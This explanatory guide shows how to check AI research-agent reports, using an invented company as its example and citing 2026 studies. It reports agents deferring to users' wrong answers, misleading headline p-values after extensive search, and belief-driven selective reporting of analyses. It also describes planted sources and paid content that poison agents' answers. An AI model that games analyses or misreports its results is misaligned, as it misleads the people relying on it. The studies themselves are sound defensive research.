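The November 2026 study *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* shows at which step the opposing evidence disappears. For the study, researchers at Amazon Web Services built small collections of invented documents, some supporting the right answer to a question and others a wrong one. In some trials, the user also said they believed the wrong answer but weren't sure, and asked the agent to check. The table gives the resulting drop in accuracy, in percentage points, for the six models that clearly did worse.

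| Model | Fall in correct answers | Fall in finding opposing evidence | Fall in opening it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The two GPT models' searches mostly didn't return the opposing documents. Qwen3-Next usually had them in its results but often didn't open them. The last three models opened them nearly as often as before and still gave more wrong answers. MiniMax M2.5 repeated the user's wrong answer in 45% of the trials in which it had opened a document contradicting that answer. Among the other Claude models, Fable 5 had too many missing responses for a comparison, and the rest showed no clear effect.

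Telling an agent to look for evidence against its leading answer can make it more accurate, but opening more opposing documents doesn't guarantee a better answer. With this instruction, Qwen3-Next opened opposing documents 22.5 points more often, and its accuracy rose by 23 points. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points, although it opened them hardly any more often. MiniMax M2.5 opened them 7 points more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. A reader who sees critical documents in a report's source list therefore can't assume that the agent gave them any weight.

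The experiments used a simple setting in which most documents were about one sentence long, each question had one factual answer, and the search tool matched keywords, so a query that included the wrong name naturally returned documents about it. The paper also describes its tests of the extra instructions as exploratory. Still, the differences between models are large enough to be a reason not to rely on one instruction for every product.

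### Planted and misleading sources

A planted source is a document a third party puts online to change what agents report. It is harder to deal with than a biased search because it changes the pool itself. If a promoter adds two favourable articles to the ten documents about Norvik, the pool average rises from 0 to 2/12, or +0.17, so even a perfect correction for biased search would return +0.17.

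*DRNoise* (2026) tested how much one false document reduces agents' accuracy. Each of its 100 tasks has an answer that an agent can work out from ordinary records, such as which supplier held a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the same answer. The researchers then added one short, ordinary-looking summary that stated a wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 96% to 26% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 82% to 16% for GPT-5.4, from 89% to 1% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82% to 1% for MiMo v2.5.

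In all 100 of GPT-5.4's runs with the false summary, its searches also returned at least one of the genuine records. But it searched less than in runs without the summary, 4.5 times on average instead of 7.1, and gathered a complete set of records in 16 runs instead of 45. A general instruction to verify the evidence raised its score from 12 correct answers to 28. More specific instructions to distinguish summaries from the underlying records raised it to 64 or 67, although they had the advantage of anticipating the kind of false document used. When the researchers gave the model all the records along with the false summary, it got 91 right. It could evidently reconcile the evidence, but often relied on the summary when it had to search for the records itself.

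Misleading documents can distort long reports too. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two open-source systems, DeerFlow and WebThinker, on 100 research tasks, running each with three models (DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro). No report adopted the false conclusion they had prepared for its task when the sources included no misleading documents, but 54.7% did when the sources included one. Adding more documents raised the share only slightly, to a peak of 61% with three. The share was highest, at 85.5%, when a false document arrived just before the agent began to write, presumably because no further research could contradict it. It was 40.5% when the document arrived at the start.

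The style and number of false documents also affected the agents. False documents misled them in 61% of cases when written like a research paper and in 37.5% when written like a social media post. Gemini Deep Research adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one false document and in 54% when given three. The Gemini figures may not apply to ordinary web searches, because the researchers had to supply the documents as the user's own files, which an agent may have more reason to trust.

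The defences helped unevenly. Without them, DeerFlow adopted the false conclusion in 60–76% of reports, depending on the model. Telling it to verify evidence before relying on it reduced this to 37–57%, and having a second agent check each claim in the finished report reduced it to 20–58%. Using both defences worked best with two of the models, with the false conclusion adopted in 15% of reports in the best case, but worked worse than either defence alone with Intern-S1-Pro. The second agent searched the same contaminated sources, so it could find the false document again.

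Zhu and colleagues also report that five models, asked directly, recognised every document as misleading, though the researchers had discarded or rewritten any that fooled one of the five. Still, the result suggests that asking a model directly about a single source can expose a falsehood the same model would accept in the middle of a long task. Neither *DRNoise* nor this study tested GPT-5.6 or any newer OpenAI model.

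How easily an outsider could plant material depends partly on where agents get their information. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, counted citations to sites where anyone can write, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. Over 176 questions, these made up 12.1% of the citations by Gemini Deep Research, 0.4% of those by OpenAI's agent (running on o4-mini), and 17% to 19% of those by three open-source systems. The same few pages kept coming up. For example, Gemini cited one video about cancelling an internet contract in answers to 19 different questions. The researchers chose topics on which community advice is useful, so the shares are probably lower for questions about company accounts. Blocking all such sites stopped the manipulation in their simulations but made the reports worse.

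Some vendors already charge to influence what AI search tools cite. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, published articles about a concept they had invented, and 8 of 10 AI search services cited them within a week. They also paid a vendor $14 to promote a made-up research topic, and one service cited the vendor's posts within an hour. The vendor result comes from a single purchase, and an invented concept is the easiest case because no genuine pages compete with it. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, points out that the researchers' posts on other topics mostly were not cited. Citations about a small company that few people write about are probably easier to influence than citations about Microsoft.

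The trade in planting sources to influence AI answers has continued despite being exposed. In March 2026, Chinese media revealed that an AI service had recommended a smart wristband that did not exist. Three months later, *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), an article in the newspaper Beijing Youth Daily (北京青年报), found that the business was continuing under more respectable names and that the publicity had made more people aware of it. An expert quoted in the article explains that a model can present a claim as a consensus when it is repeated often, in a tidy format and under what look like many sources. Google has since extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search engine, but Southern (2026), in *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*, doubts that the policies are easy to enforce. This evidence shows that planting sources is cheap,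 but not that a planted source has misled a real investor or official.

### A check for readers without logs

Most readers have only the finished report, so they can't compute an average corrected for selection. They can still put the opposite question to a research agent, compare the two reports, and list the types of source that are missing. These checks matter most for debate-style questions, where the DeepTRACE audit found that one-sided answers were common.

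The opposite question should be run, not just imagined. When Leung and Urminsky asked people to consider beforehand how the opposite search term might have changed their views, those who had looked up benefits and those who had looked up risks still differed by 0.87 points, down from 1.67. A second search of the participants' own choosing didn't help. Results that covered both sides did change people's views, and participants found them just as useful and relevant as one-sided results.

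For the Norvik report, the trustee could ask one neutral question ("What would most affect Norvik's sales over the next five years?") and one opposite question ("What evidence suggests that Norvik will lose market share?"). Using a new session for each keeps the first answer from influencing the second search. Running the neutral question twice would also give an idea of how much two reports differ by chance. Zhou and colleagues found that across five runs of the same BrowseComp question, the similarity of the search queries fell from 0.53 in the first round to 0.16 in the third.

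Running the same question through a different product can widen the search further. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) compared five search systems on 11,000 real queries and found that they differed sharply in the sources they cited. Two products can still draw on the same planted page, so agreement between them does not prove that they are right.

Before reading the new reports, the trustee should list who would know if the claim were false, because a list made afterwards tends to contain whatever the agent happened to find. For Norvik, the list would include its customers, rivals, lenders, former employees and any laboratory that has tested the pump. The documents to check are tender notices, rivals' accounts, loan terms, court records and test results. If the original report cites only the company and a trade magazine, the trustee can use the list to decide where else to look.

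The comparison works best fact by fact, since a selective report can cite a balanced document for its good half. It might look like this (the results are invented):

| Fact | Original report | Neutral question | Opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service income rose 21% | Yes | Yes | No |
| Two of the three largest customers renewed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Orders for the coming year fell 12% | No | Yes | Yes |
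| 30% of sales are out to tender | No | No | Yes |
| Independent test of the pump's electricity use | No | No | No |

The omission of the fall in orders is the clearest sign of a slant, because the fall was easy to find with a neutral question and appeared in a document that the original report cited. Finding the tender took a more pointed question, so an honest agent could have missed it, but it matters most for the investment decision. None of the reports includes a test, and the trustee could ask Norvik for one.

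Asking the opposite question will nearly always turn up something, because every company has critics. An omitted fact matters if it comes from a good source and would change the decision. A customer's tender notice for work that makes up 30% of the company's sales meets both conditions, but three anonymous complaints about late deliveries probably don't. Several critical articles that trace back to one short seller's report count as one source.

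The conclusion of the opposite report should carry no weight of its own, because the question suggests an answer and some models follow such suggestions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) found that, for health questions, wording that presupposes the wrong answer often outweighed helpful documents. If an agent argues for Norvik when asked about its strengths and against it when asked about its weaknesses, the trustee has learned that the agent follows the question, but the facts it found are still useful.

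Where a fact decides the matter, the trustee should open the underlying record rather than a summary, or give the record directly to the agent. Having the record helped GPT-5.4 a great deal in *DRNoise*. Three runs of about five minutes and an hour of comparison are little work for a large investment. Some documents will remain unavailable, such as the two customers' renewal terms. As with the two paywalled documents in the pool of ten, the trustee can ask whether the investment would still make sense if the missing documents were as unfavourable as possible. If it wouldn't, Norvik should produce the contracts before the fund pays.

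## Checking whether a data analysis was picked from many

None of the three reports about Norvik Pumps contained an independent test of the new pump's electricity use. Suppose the trustee asks for evidence, and Norvik sends a year of meter readings from 300 of its pumps and 300 rival pumps, with an analysis that shows a 20% saving. The arithmetic is right, and anyone can repeat it. But the same readings may support other figures, and the analyst could have tried dozens of calculations before choosing this one. Looking for missing documents won't reveal that, because the trustee already has all the data.

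### One dataset, many defensible answers

An analysis path is one complete set of choices (variables, sample, model) that leads from a dataset to a reported result. With Norvik's readings, the analyst can measure electricity per hour or per cubic metre of water, keep or drop the first month, keep or drop pumps that broke down, and allow for the season or ignore it. The comparison can be with all rival pumps, those of the same size, or those in the same factory. That makes

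$$2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 48$$

paths. Three of them might give these results (the figures are invented):

| Electricity measured | Comparison | Pumps that broke down | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per hour | All rival pumps | Dropped | 20% |
| Per cubic metre | Same size | Kept | 9% |
| Per cubic metre | Same factory | Kept | 5% |

An engineer could defend each of these, though not equally well. Electricity per hour is what the customer pays for, but if the new pumps tend to do lighter work, they will use less electricity per hour even if their design is no better. The choice matters because the ministry's efficiency rule pays off if the saving is 20% but not if it is 5%.

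The same thing happens with real data. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for one American share fund and asked, among other things, whether trading volume had grown. Agents that counted dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, and agents that counted shares found a fall of 4.6%. Both can be right because the fund's price rose, so fewer shares could be worth more money.

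The agents' choice of method depended partly on the model they ran on. To measure how efficient the market was, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose one standard statistic, while all 50 running on Claude Opus 4.6 chose another. Ten analyses from one product may therefore agree only because its model tends to choose the same method. Reviews by other agents left the spread of results almost unchanged. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports narrowed the spread a great deal, but mostly because the agents copied those reports.

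### Agents with opposing beliefs

If a dataset supports several answers, an analyst's beliefs may decide which one gets reported. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou tested this in July 2026 with four questions on which researchers disagree: whether immigration affects public support for the welfare state, coffee affects health, social media affects teenagers' mental health, and the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body mass index.

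For each question, the researchers wrote two opposing beliefs and gave each belief to 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, for a total of 160 agents. The agents with opposing beliefs had the same data and the same instruction to analyse it rigorously, and nobody told them to reach a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 models as its finding.

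The agents' results on immigration can be compared with those of 42 human teams with known views who had already analysed the same survey data. Each estimate is the change in support for welfare programmes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The average estimates of pro- and anti-immigration teams differed by 2.8 percentage points of support. The agents' averages differed by 2.0 points, which is 72% of the human gap when calculated from unrounded figures.

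The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, so that the data held no real link between immigration and attitudes. A gap of 0.008 remained, which must have come from the agents' choices. Agents with opposing beliefs also diverged on the other three questions. On immigration, they still diverged when GPT-5.4 replaced Claude and when every agent had to estimate the same quantity.

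### How the bias entered and why reviewers missed it

In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results. Their results diverged in later rounds because each agent looked at its results before deciding what to try next. In one case, two agents got almost identical small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took its estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries were distorting the result and adjusted for them in the next round.

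The agents also favoured different measures. Models based on the share of residents born abroad mostly gave negative results, while those based on recent migration tended to give positive ones, and the pro-immigration agents were more likely to use recent migration. The agents widened the gap further when they chose which model to report. On all four questions, the model that an agent reported was closer to its belief than the average model from its tenth round.

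An AI reviewer running on GPT-5.4 still passed 137 of the 160 analyses (86%). Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics judged each of 40 analyses, and a majority passed 31 (78%). The reviewers saw a summary of the chosen analysis, about as detailed as in a published paper, and had to decide whether the analysis contained an error serious enough to make the estimate untrustworthy. Adjusting for differences between countries isn't an error of that kind. It is suspicious only if the reviewer knows that the agent did it after an unwelcome result, and the reviewers couldn't tell because the summary left out the other 99 models.

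The pass rates show that most of the analyses looked acceptable, but they say little about whether an AI reviewer can find the bad ones. The AI agreed with the human majority on 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. If it passed those 40 at its usual rate, and its verdicts had nothing to do with the humans', they would still agree on

$$0.86 \times 0.78 + 0.14 \times 0.22 = 0.70$$

of them. (Miao and colleagues use a measure designed for high pass rates, on which the agreement counts as moderate.)

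One agent's complete analysis, with all 100 models, took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. A promoter could spend about $34 to run twenty agents biased toward Norvik's pump, then choose from their 2,000 models.

### Two studies in which belief mattered less

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses run with four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) on three datasets. One dataset came from a study in which 29 human teams had tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty of those teams found significant evidence that they do, and nine did not. The other two datasets concerned the effect of AI help on programmers' speed and the link between television news and political views. Some agents got a neutral request, some were told that the hypothesis was plausible or implausible,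 and some were told to search for support for it.

The instructions to search had a much larger effect than the stated beliefs, which made only a modest difference. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, among agents given the strongest instruction to find support than among agents told that the hypothesis was implausible. An AI auditor then reviewed the full record of each run, including failed attempts, which evidently gave it more evidence than a summary would. It rejected 21% to 23% of the analyses under the neutral and belief prompts, and 53% to 57% of those under instructions to search. Excluding the rejected analyses reduced the effect of the prompts but did not eliminate it.

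*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) returned to the immigration question with two newer agents, Claude Code on Opus 4.7 and Codex on GPT-5.5. Each agent ran 20 times with a neutral request, 20 times with an anti-immigration belief, and 20 times with an instruction to select the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies. The belief hardly changed either agent's average estimate. The instruction to select raised the share of runs in which the agent declared the hypothesis supported from 10% to 90% for Claude Code, but only from 15% to 25% for Codex.

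Claude Code's estimates changed much less than its conclusions. The share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose from 19% to 26%, an increase that could be due to chance. The agent had mostly described similar numbers differently, so someone who read only the executive summary would get a very different impression from someone who read the table of results.

| Study | How much the agents searched | Effect of a belief | Effect of an instruction to find support |
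|---|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | 100 models each, as required | 72% of the human gap | Not part of the study |
| Bertran and colleagues | As much as the agent chose | Modest | 34 to 66 points more support than with a sceptical belief |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | As much as the agent chose | Little or none | 80 points more support for Claude Code, 10 for Codex |

The amount of searching probably explains part of the disagreement. Miao and colleagues required 100 models from each agent, let it see its earlier results, and reminded it of its perspective in every round. In the first round, before that search began, their agents barely differed either. The studies also measured different things. Miao and colleagues compared the single estimate each agent chose to report, whereas Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates from each run, which hides any bias in the final choice.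 Bertran and colleagues fixed the quantity to estimate, which gave the agents fewer choices, but that can't fully explain the disagreement, because the gap in the July study remained under the same restriction.

The results also depend on the model. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the July experiment on immigration with the original prompts and a corrected version of the data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave much the same result as before, with 13 of 18 anti-immigration agents reporting a significant negative effect and 9 of 19 pro-immigration agents reporting a significant positive one. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna, no agent reported a significant result in line with its belief. The July finding therefore seems sound for the model tested but is a poor guide to the models people use now.

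### How searching produces false positives

The newer models can still mislead when a user asks for something striking. To see why, it helps to know how easily chance alone produces an impressive result. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%. One test of an effect that doesn't exist will therefore give a false positive 5% of the time. With 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one is

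$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64$$

or 64%, and with 100 it is 99.4%. Real searches usually do somewhat better than this, because the tests overlap. If two paths through Norvik's readings differ only in whether they drop the first month, they will mostly succeed or fail together, and 20 such paths might behave like five independent ones, for which the chance is 23%. If all 20 were identical, it would be 5%.

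Gunsilius and colleagues measured how far agents search in practice. They simulated an employment programme with no effect, recorded nine outcomes at two dates, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect, which was always false, in 54% of the datasets, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%. Eighteen independent tests, one per outcome and date, would give at least one false positive only 60% of the time, so at least the last three agents must have tried more tests than that, for instance by varying the sample or the control variables. The researchers count Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol among the latest coding agents, so the problem isn't confined to old models.

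Nobody had asked these agents to cheat, and the request encouraged them to discuss the exploratory nature of the finding. Three of the four usually adjusted for the number of tests, typically more than 300, somewhere in the report. But the p-value they returned for the headline finding was never the adjusted one. Depending on the agent, only 7% to 25% of the reports with a significant result gave the adjusted figure in their opening. A trustee who receives a p-value from an agent should therefore look further down the report for the number of tests.

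However, the agent's own count of its tests is not a reliable basis for a correction. It covers only the tests the agent happened to run on this dataset, and other data might have led it to run different ones. In one application, GPT-6.1-Sol counted 26 tests and raised a p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. In repeat runs on parts of the same data, its count varied from 6 to 194.

### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose judging a reported result by its m-value, the probability that an analysis path on the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the one reported. A p-value instead concerns other data that might have been observed, with the analysis path held fixed.

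Suppose that agents produce 1,000 reasonable paths through Norvik's meter readings, with more choices than the five listed above, and that 12 of them give a saving of 20% or more. The m-value of Norvik's claim is

$$m = \frac{12}{1000} = 0.012$$

About one path in 83 is as favourable as the one that Norvik sent. This is the one-sided version, which suits a claim whose direction is clear in advance. Miao and colleagues normally use a two-sided version that doubles the smaller tail:

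$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}$$

where $t_0$ is the reported result and $T$ the result of a path drawn at random. Norvik's claim then has an m-value of 0.024, so anyone who quotes an m-value should say which version it is. With 1,000 independent paths, the sampling error on 0.012 is about 0.003. Paths from the same agent resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger.

To generate the analysis paths for the immigration question, Miao and colleagues ran 20 agents with a pro-immigration belief, 20 with an anti-immigration belief and 20 with none. They logged every model, about 6,000 in all, instead of only the chosen ones, and kept the 4,392 that passed AI review. The whole set cost about $100. Of the models kept, 71% gave a negative estimate, but the middle 95% of estimates ranged from strongly negative to clearly positive, so either side could have found a significant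 result.

The researchers then placed 897 analyses by the human teams within this range. If the teams had reported paths at random, 5% of their analyses would have had an m-value below 0.05. The actual share was 13.5%, and among the statistically significant analyses it was 40%. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting, but human results could also fall at the edges of the range because people use methods that agents don't. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that none of the agents' paths used.

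### When the sampled paths mislead

An m-value is only as good as the set of paths behind it. If Norvik's promoter adds 1,000 paths from agents that believe in the pump, and 300 of those show a saving of at least 20%, the one-sided m-value becomes

$$\frac{12 + 300}{2000} = 0.156$$

and the claim looks ordinary, although neither the claim nor the data has changed. Unreasonable paths can have the opposite effect. If 500 of the original 1,000 paths included pumps that were switched off, and so found no saving at all, removing them would double the m-value from 0.012 to 0.024.

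A rare path can also be the best one. If the meters in one factory were faulty and only 12 agents noticed, their results would have a very low m-value but deserve the most trust. A low m-value is therefore a reason to ask why the analyst chose that path, and the analyst may have had a good reason.

Agents can also all overlook the same method. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a straight-line trend, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study of similar questions, though the wording of the task may be part of the reason. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) notes that the agents in the July study varied seven kinds of choice that the researchers had set in advance, and that fixed lists can miss small decisions that change the conclusion.

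An m-value can fail to detect selection if every agent searches in the same way. Gunsilius and colleagues wrote a prompt as if from a researcher at a pro-immigration think tank, asking GPT-6-Luna for the most compelling finding on immigration and welfare. The agent tried six outcomes and reported the one with the clearest negative estimate, which had a p-value of 0.0123. The estimate's two-sided m-value was an unremarkable 0.23, because about 12% of 811 paths from similar agents were at least as negative.

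To measure the selection directly, the researchers ran the agent again with the same instructions on random subsets of the countries. It chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 runs where that analysis gave a p-value at least as low as the original, but in only 32 of 500 where it didn't. From these counts they estimated that a favourable result made the agent 2.42 times as likely to choose the analysis as it was overall. The corrected p-value is

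$$0.0123 \times 2.42 = 0.030$$

which is still below 5%, so the finding survives. In the simulated employment programme, where GPT-6-Luna had reported a false effect 98% of the time, the same correction brought the rate down to 5%.

Rerunning the analysis is a more direct test than the m-value, but it takes hundreds of reruns and requires the original data, prompt and agent. It also assumes that the user wrote the prompt without looking at the results. If the user rewrote the prompt twenty times and kept the answer they liked best, rerunning the final prompt cannot detect that selection.

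### Registering one path or publishing them all

Researchers can leave less room for selection, rather than trying to detect it afterwards, by registering an analysis in advance. Before anyone sees the data, they write down how they will analyse it and the rule for interpreting the result, then lodge the plan where they can't change it. For a new test of Norvik's pump, the plan might specify electricity per cubic metre, a comparison within the same factory, no exclusions, and success only if the saving is clearly above 10%. With a single test, the false-positive rate is the stated 5%.

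Registration also makes it easier to detect real effects. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave their simulated programme a modest effect on employment, a test fixed in advance detected it 79% of the time. A test that let the agent search and then corrected for the search detected an effect only 50% of the time.

But registration works badly for data that already exist. Norvik has had its meter readings for months, and an agent can fit 100 models in 15 minutes, so the company could find the most favorable analysis in the morning and register it in the afternoon. The date on a plan shows that the plan came before the analysis only if the author had no access to the data at that time. Someone also has to compare the plan with the finished report. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, human teams ran 1.8 times as many models as they had planned, and Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many.

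A rule for reaching a conclusion seems to offer little protection if the agent writes it after hearing which answer the user wants. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change of verdict mainly to plans without such a rule, and 12 of its 20 plans had none when it was told to find support. Their own counts make this explanation doubtful, because they imply that at least six of the eight runs with a rule also declared support. Under the neutral request, none of the 11 runs with a rule did.

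For existing data, the better remedy is to publish the results of all reasonable analysis paths, which researchers call a multiverse analysis. Gao and Xiao divided this work among several agents. One listed the possible choices for a published study, another judged which were valid before any estimates existed, a third ran the resulting paths, and a fourth checked the code. They applied this method to ten studies from a management journal, at a median cost of $56 per study. The share of paths that kept both the direction and the statistical significance of the published result ranged from zero in two studies to 78% for one outcome in another. A much larger share usually kept the direction, whether or not the result was significant.

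These shares are not probabilities that a study is right. Near-duplicate paths each count once, so a list with many variants of one choice gives that choice extra weight. Gao and Xiao did not choose all ten studies at random. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect, and that there is no single correct set of paths. A rival of Norvik could use this to hide a real saving among dozens of weak analyses. People will also disagree about which choices are reasonable. In three of the ten studies, the checking agent rejected a choice behind the study's main result, and the study's authors might well have rejected the agent's alternatives.

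The trustee can use both methods, since Norvik has old data and could still run a new test. For the meter readings, someone with no stake in the result should settle the list of 48 analysis paths before running any of them, and Norvik should publish all the results. If most show a saving of about 5%, the trustee can value the company on that figure, and pay for a 20% saving only if an independent laboratory confirms it in a test registered beforehand.

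## Checking claims, citations and stated confidence

The trustee has looked for documents that the report on Norvik Pumps left out, and has asked for every reasonable analysis of the meter readings. The trustee still has to check the report's dozens of figures, dates and descriptions, most of which have a link. Some may be wrong or go beyond what their sources support, and the report may state its forecast with more confidence than the evidence justifies. Checking all this takes more patience than expertise, as long as the trustee follows the steps in the right order.

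### Five steps

The trustee starts by splitting the report into claims, each of which could be true or false on its own. "A second factory opened on schedule" contains two claims, since the factory could have opened late. Tables also contain claims, as does a remark that a company doesn't publish a figure.

The next step is to match each claim to a particular sentence or table cell, not just a document. Even a genuine quotation may not fully support the claim. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a test of medical answers, 98% of Claude Opus 5's claims came with at least one quotation that appeared in the source, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims. Most of the rest had partial support.

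Third, the trustee checks that the passage and the claim concern the same company, period, unit and definition. A figure for one quarter can't settle a claim about the year, nor can a figure for the whole group settle a claim about its pump division. If any of these differ, the passage neither supports nor refutes the claim. For example, the 12% fall in Norvik's orders doesn't refute a claim about its sales.

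Only then does the claim get a label. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, use five: verified, partially verified, unverified, refuted and not applicable. The short paragraph about Norvik would come out like this:

| Claim | Matching passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Sales grew 14% last year | Annual report: from €400 million to €436 million, or 9% | Refuted |
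| The newest pump uses a fifth less electricity than rivals | The magazine article has no figures on power consumption | Unverified |
| Service income rose 21% | Annual report, same year and same definition | Verified |
| Two of the three largest customers renewed | Annual report | Verified |
| A second factory opened | Annual report | Verified |
| It opened on schedule | Annual report | Verified |
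| Norvik will outgrow its market | None, because this is a forecast | Not applicable |

It helps to record separately whether the cited source supports a claim and whether the claim is true, as the grading rules in *CompareDR* (2026) do. Those rules also treat a claim as unresolved rather than refuted when a page doesn't open.

The last step is to judge whether the confidence of each statement matches its evidence. This needs its own step because the other four don't check the forecast, which is what the trustee would be paying for.

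### Few wrong claims, many affected memos

Luo and colleagues had four agents write investment memos on 30 large companies for each of the 12 quarters from 2023 to 2025. The agents received that quarter's official filings and earnings releases and could not search the web. Software then split the 1,440 memos into 77,272 claims and compared each one with the same documents. It refuted 1.17% to 1.77% of the claims, depending on the agent, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one refuted claim.

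The gap is mostly a matter of length. If each of $n$ claims has the same independent probability $p$ of being refuted, the chance that a memo contains at least one refuted claim is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

Claude Code's memos averaged 49.8 claims, of which 1.28% were refuted, so the formula predicts $1 - 0.9872^{49.8} = 0.47$. The other predictions in the table are calculated the same way.

| Agent | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Affected memos, predicted | Affected memos, observed |
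|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 36.94% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 40.56% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40.28% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41.11% |

All four predictions are too high, and the one for Codex is nearly double the observed figure. Differences in memo length can't explain this, because even the Codex memo with the fewest claims, 45, would have a 55% chance of an error. The predictions are too high because errors cluster in some memos. Codex memos with at least one refuted claim had 3.02 on average, about twice as many as the other agents' memos, and 25 of the 360 Codex memos had six or more.

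In a memo on Home Depot, Codex wrote in three sections that the company had not disclosed its comparable sales growth (growth adjusted for changes such as new shops), although the earnings release gives it as 0.8%. Codex also gave the same wrong figure for sales per square foot twice. Across all of Codex's memos, 132 of the 402 refuted claims were false statements that a figure was undisclosed. The other agents made two such mistakes in total.

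Spot checks are somewhat more useful when errors cluster, but not enough to show that a memo is free of errors. Suppose a memo has 50 claims and the trustee checks ten at random. If one claim is wrong, the chance of finding it is 20%. If three are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is about 50%. For a 95% chance of catching a single error, the trustee would have to check 48 claims. It makes more sense to check every claim on which the decision depends, sample the others, and check the whole memo if the sample contains an error.

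### What the refuted label misses

Human reviewers checked 200 of the claims labeled as refuted and agreed with the label for 188 (94%). Removing the mistaken labels would probably lower the share of affected memos by only a few percentage points. In a separate review of 500 extracted claims, the software had preserved the meaning of all of them and drawn the claim boundaries correctly in 96%.

The number of wrong claims that the software labelled as verified matters more. Luo and colleagues sampled 500 verified claims and chose 142 for review, but the November 2026 version of the paper has placeholders where the results should be. The software labelled 33,878 claims as verified and 1,063 as refuted, so if only 3% of the verified claims were wrong, the total number of errors would be roughly double the number it found.

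In the Home Depot memo, the software labelled three sales claims partially verified, although Codex had evidently put annual figures in the section on the latest quarter. Codex listed sales of $52.8 billion in building materials, $51.8 billion in decor and $48.6 billion in hardlines (tools and similar goods), which add up to $153.2 billion. The company's total sales were $39.7 billion for that quarter and $159.5 billion for the full year. A reader who knew nothing about Home Depot could have caught the mistake by comparing the three figures with the quarterly total.

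An investment practitioner who read some of the memos closely found four recurring kinds of error, which closely match the third step. Some claims concerned a later period, some gave a growth figure the wrong sign or size, and some drew on the wrong row of the correct table. Others confused two measures, such as operating cash flow and free cash flow. Claims about later events are especially unlikely to be labeled "refuted", because no sentence in the quarter's documents contradicts them.

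The agents in this study were given the right documents. An agent that has to find its own sources can also pick the wrong document, so its error rate may be higher. The study did not test any GPT-6 model or the current versions of Claude.

### What is cited and what is supported

When a report cites several sources, the trustee may also want to know whether the links lead to the right ones. Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, built two tables for each answer, both with a row for every statement and a column for every source. The first records which sources the answer cites for each statement, and the second which sources actually support it. Side by side, the tables for the Norvik paragraph might look like this, supposing that the magazine article also mentions the factory's timely opening:

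| Statement | Annual report: cited | Annual report: supports | Magazine: cited | Magazine: supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales grew 14% | Yes | No | No | No |
| A fifth less electricity | No | No | Yes | No |
| Service income rose 21% | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Two customers renewed | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Factory opened on schedule | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Norvik will outgrow its market | No | No | No | No |

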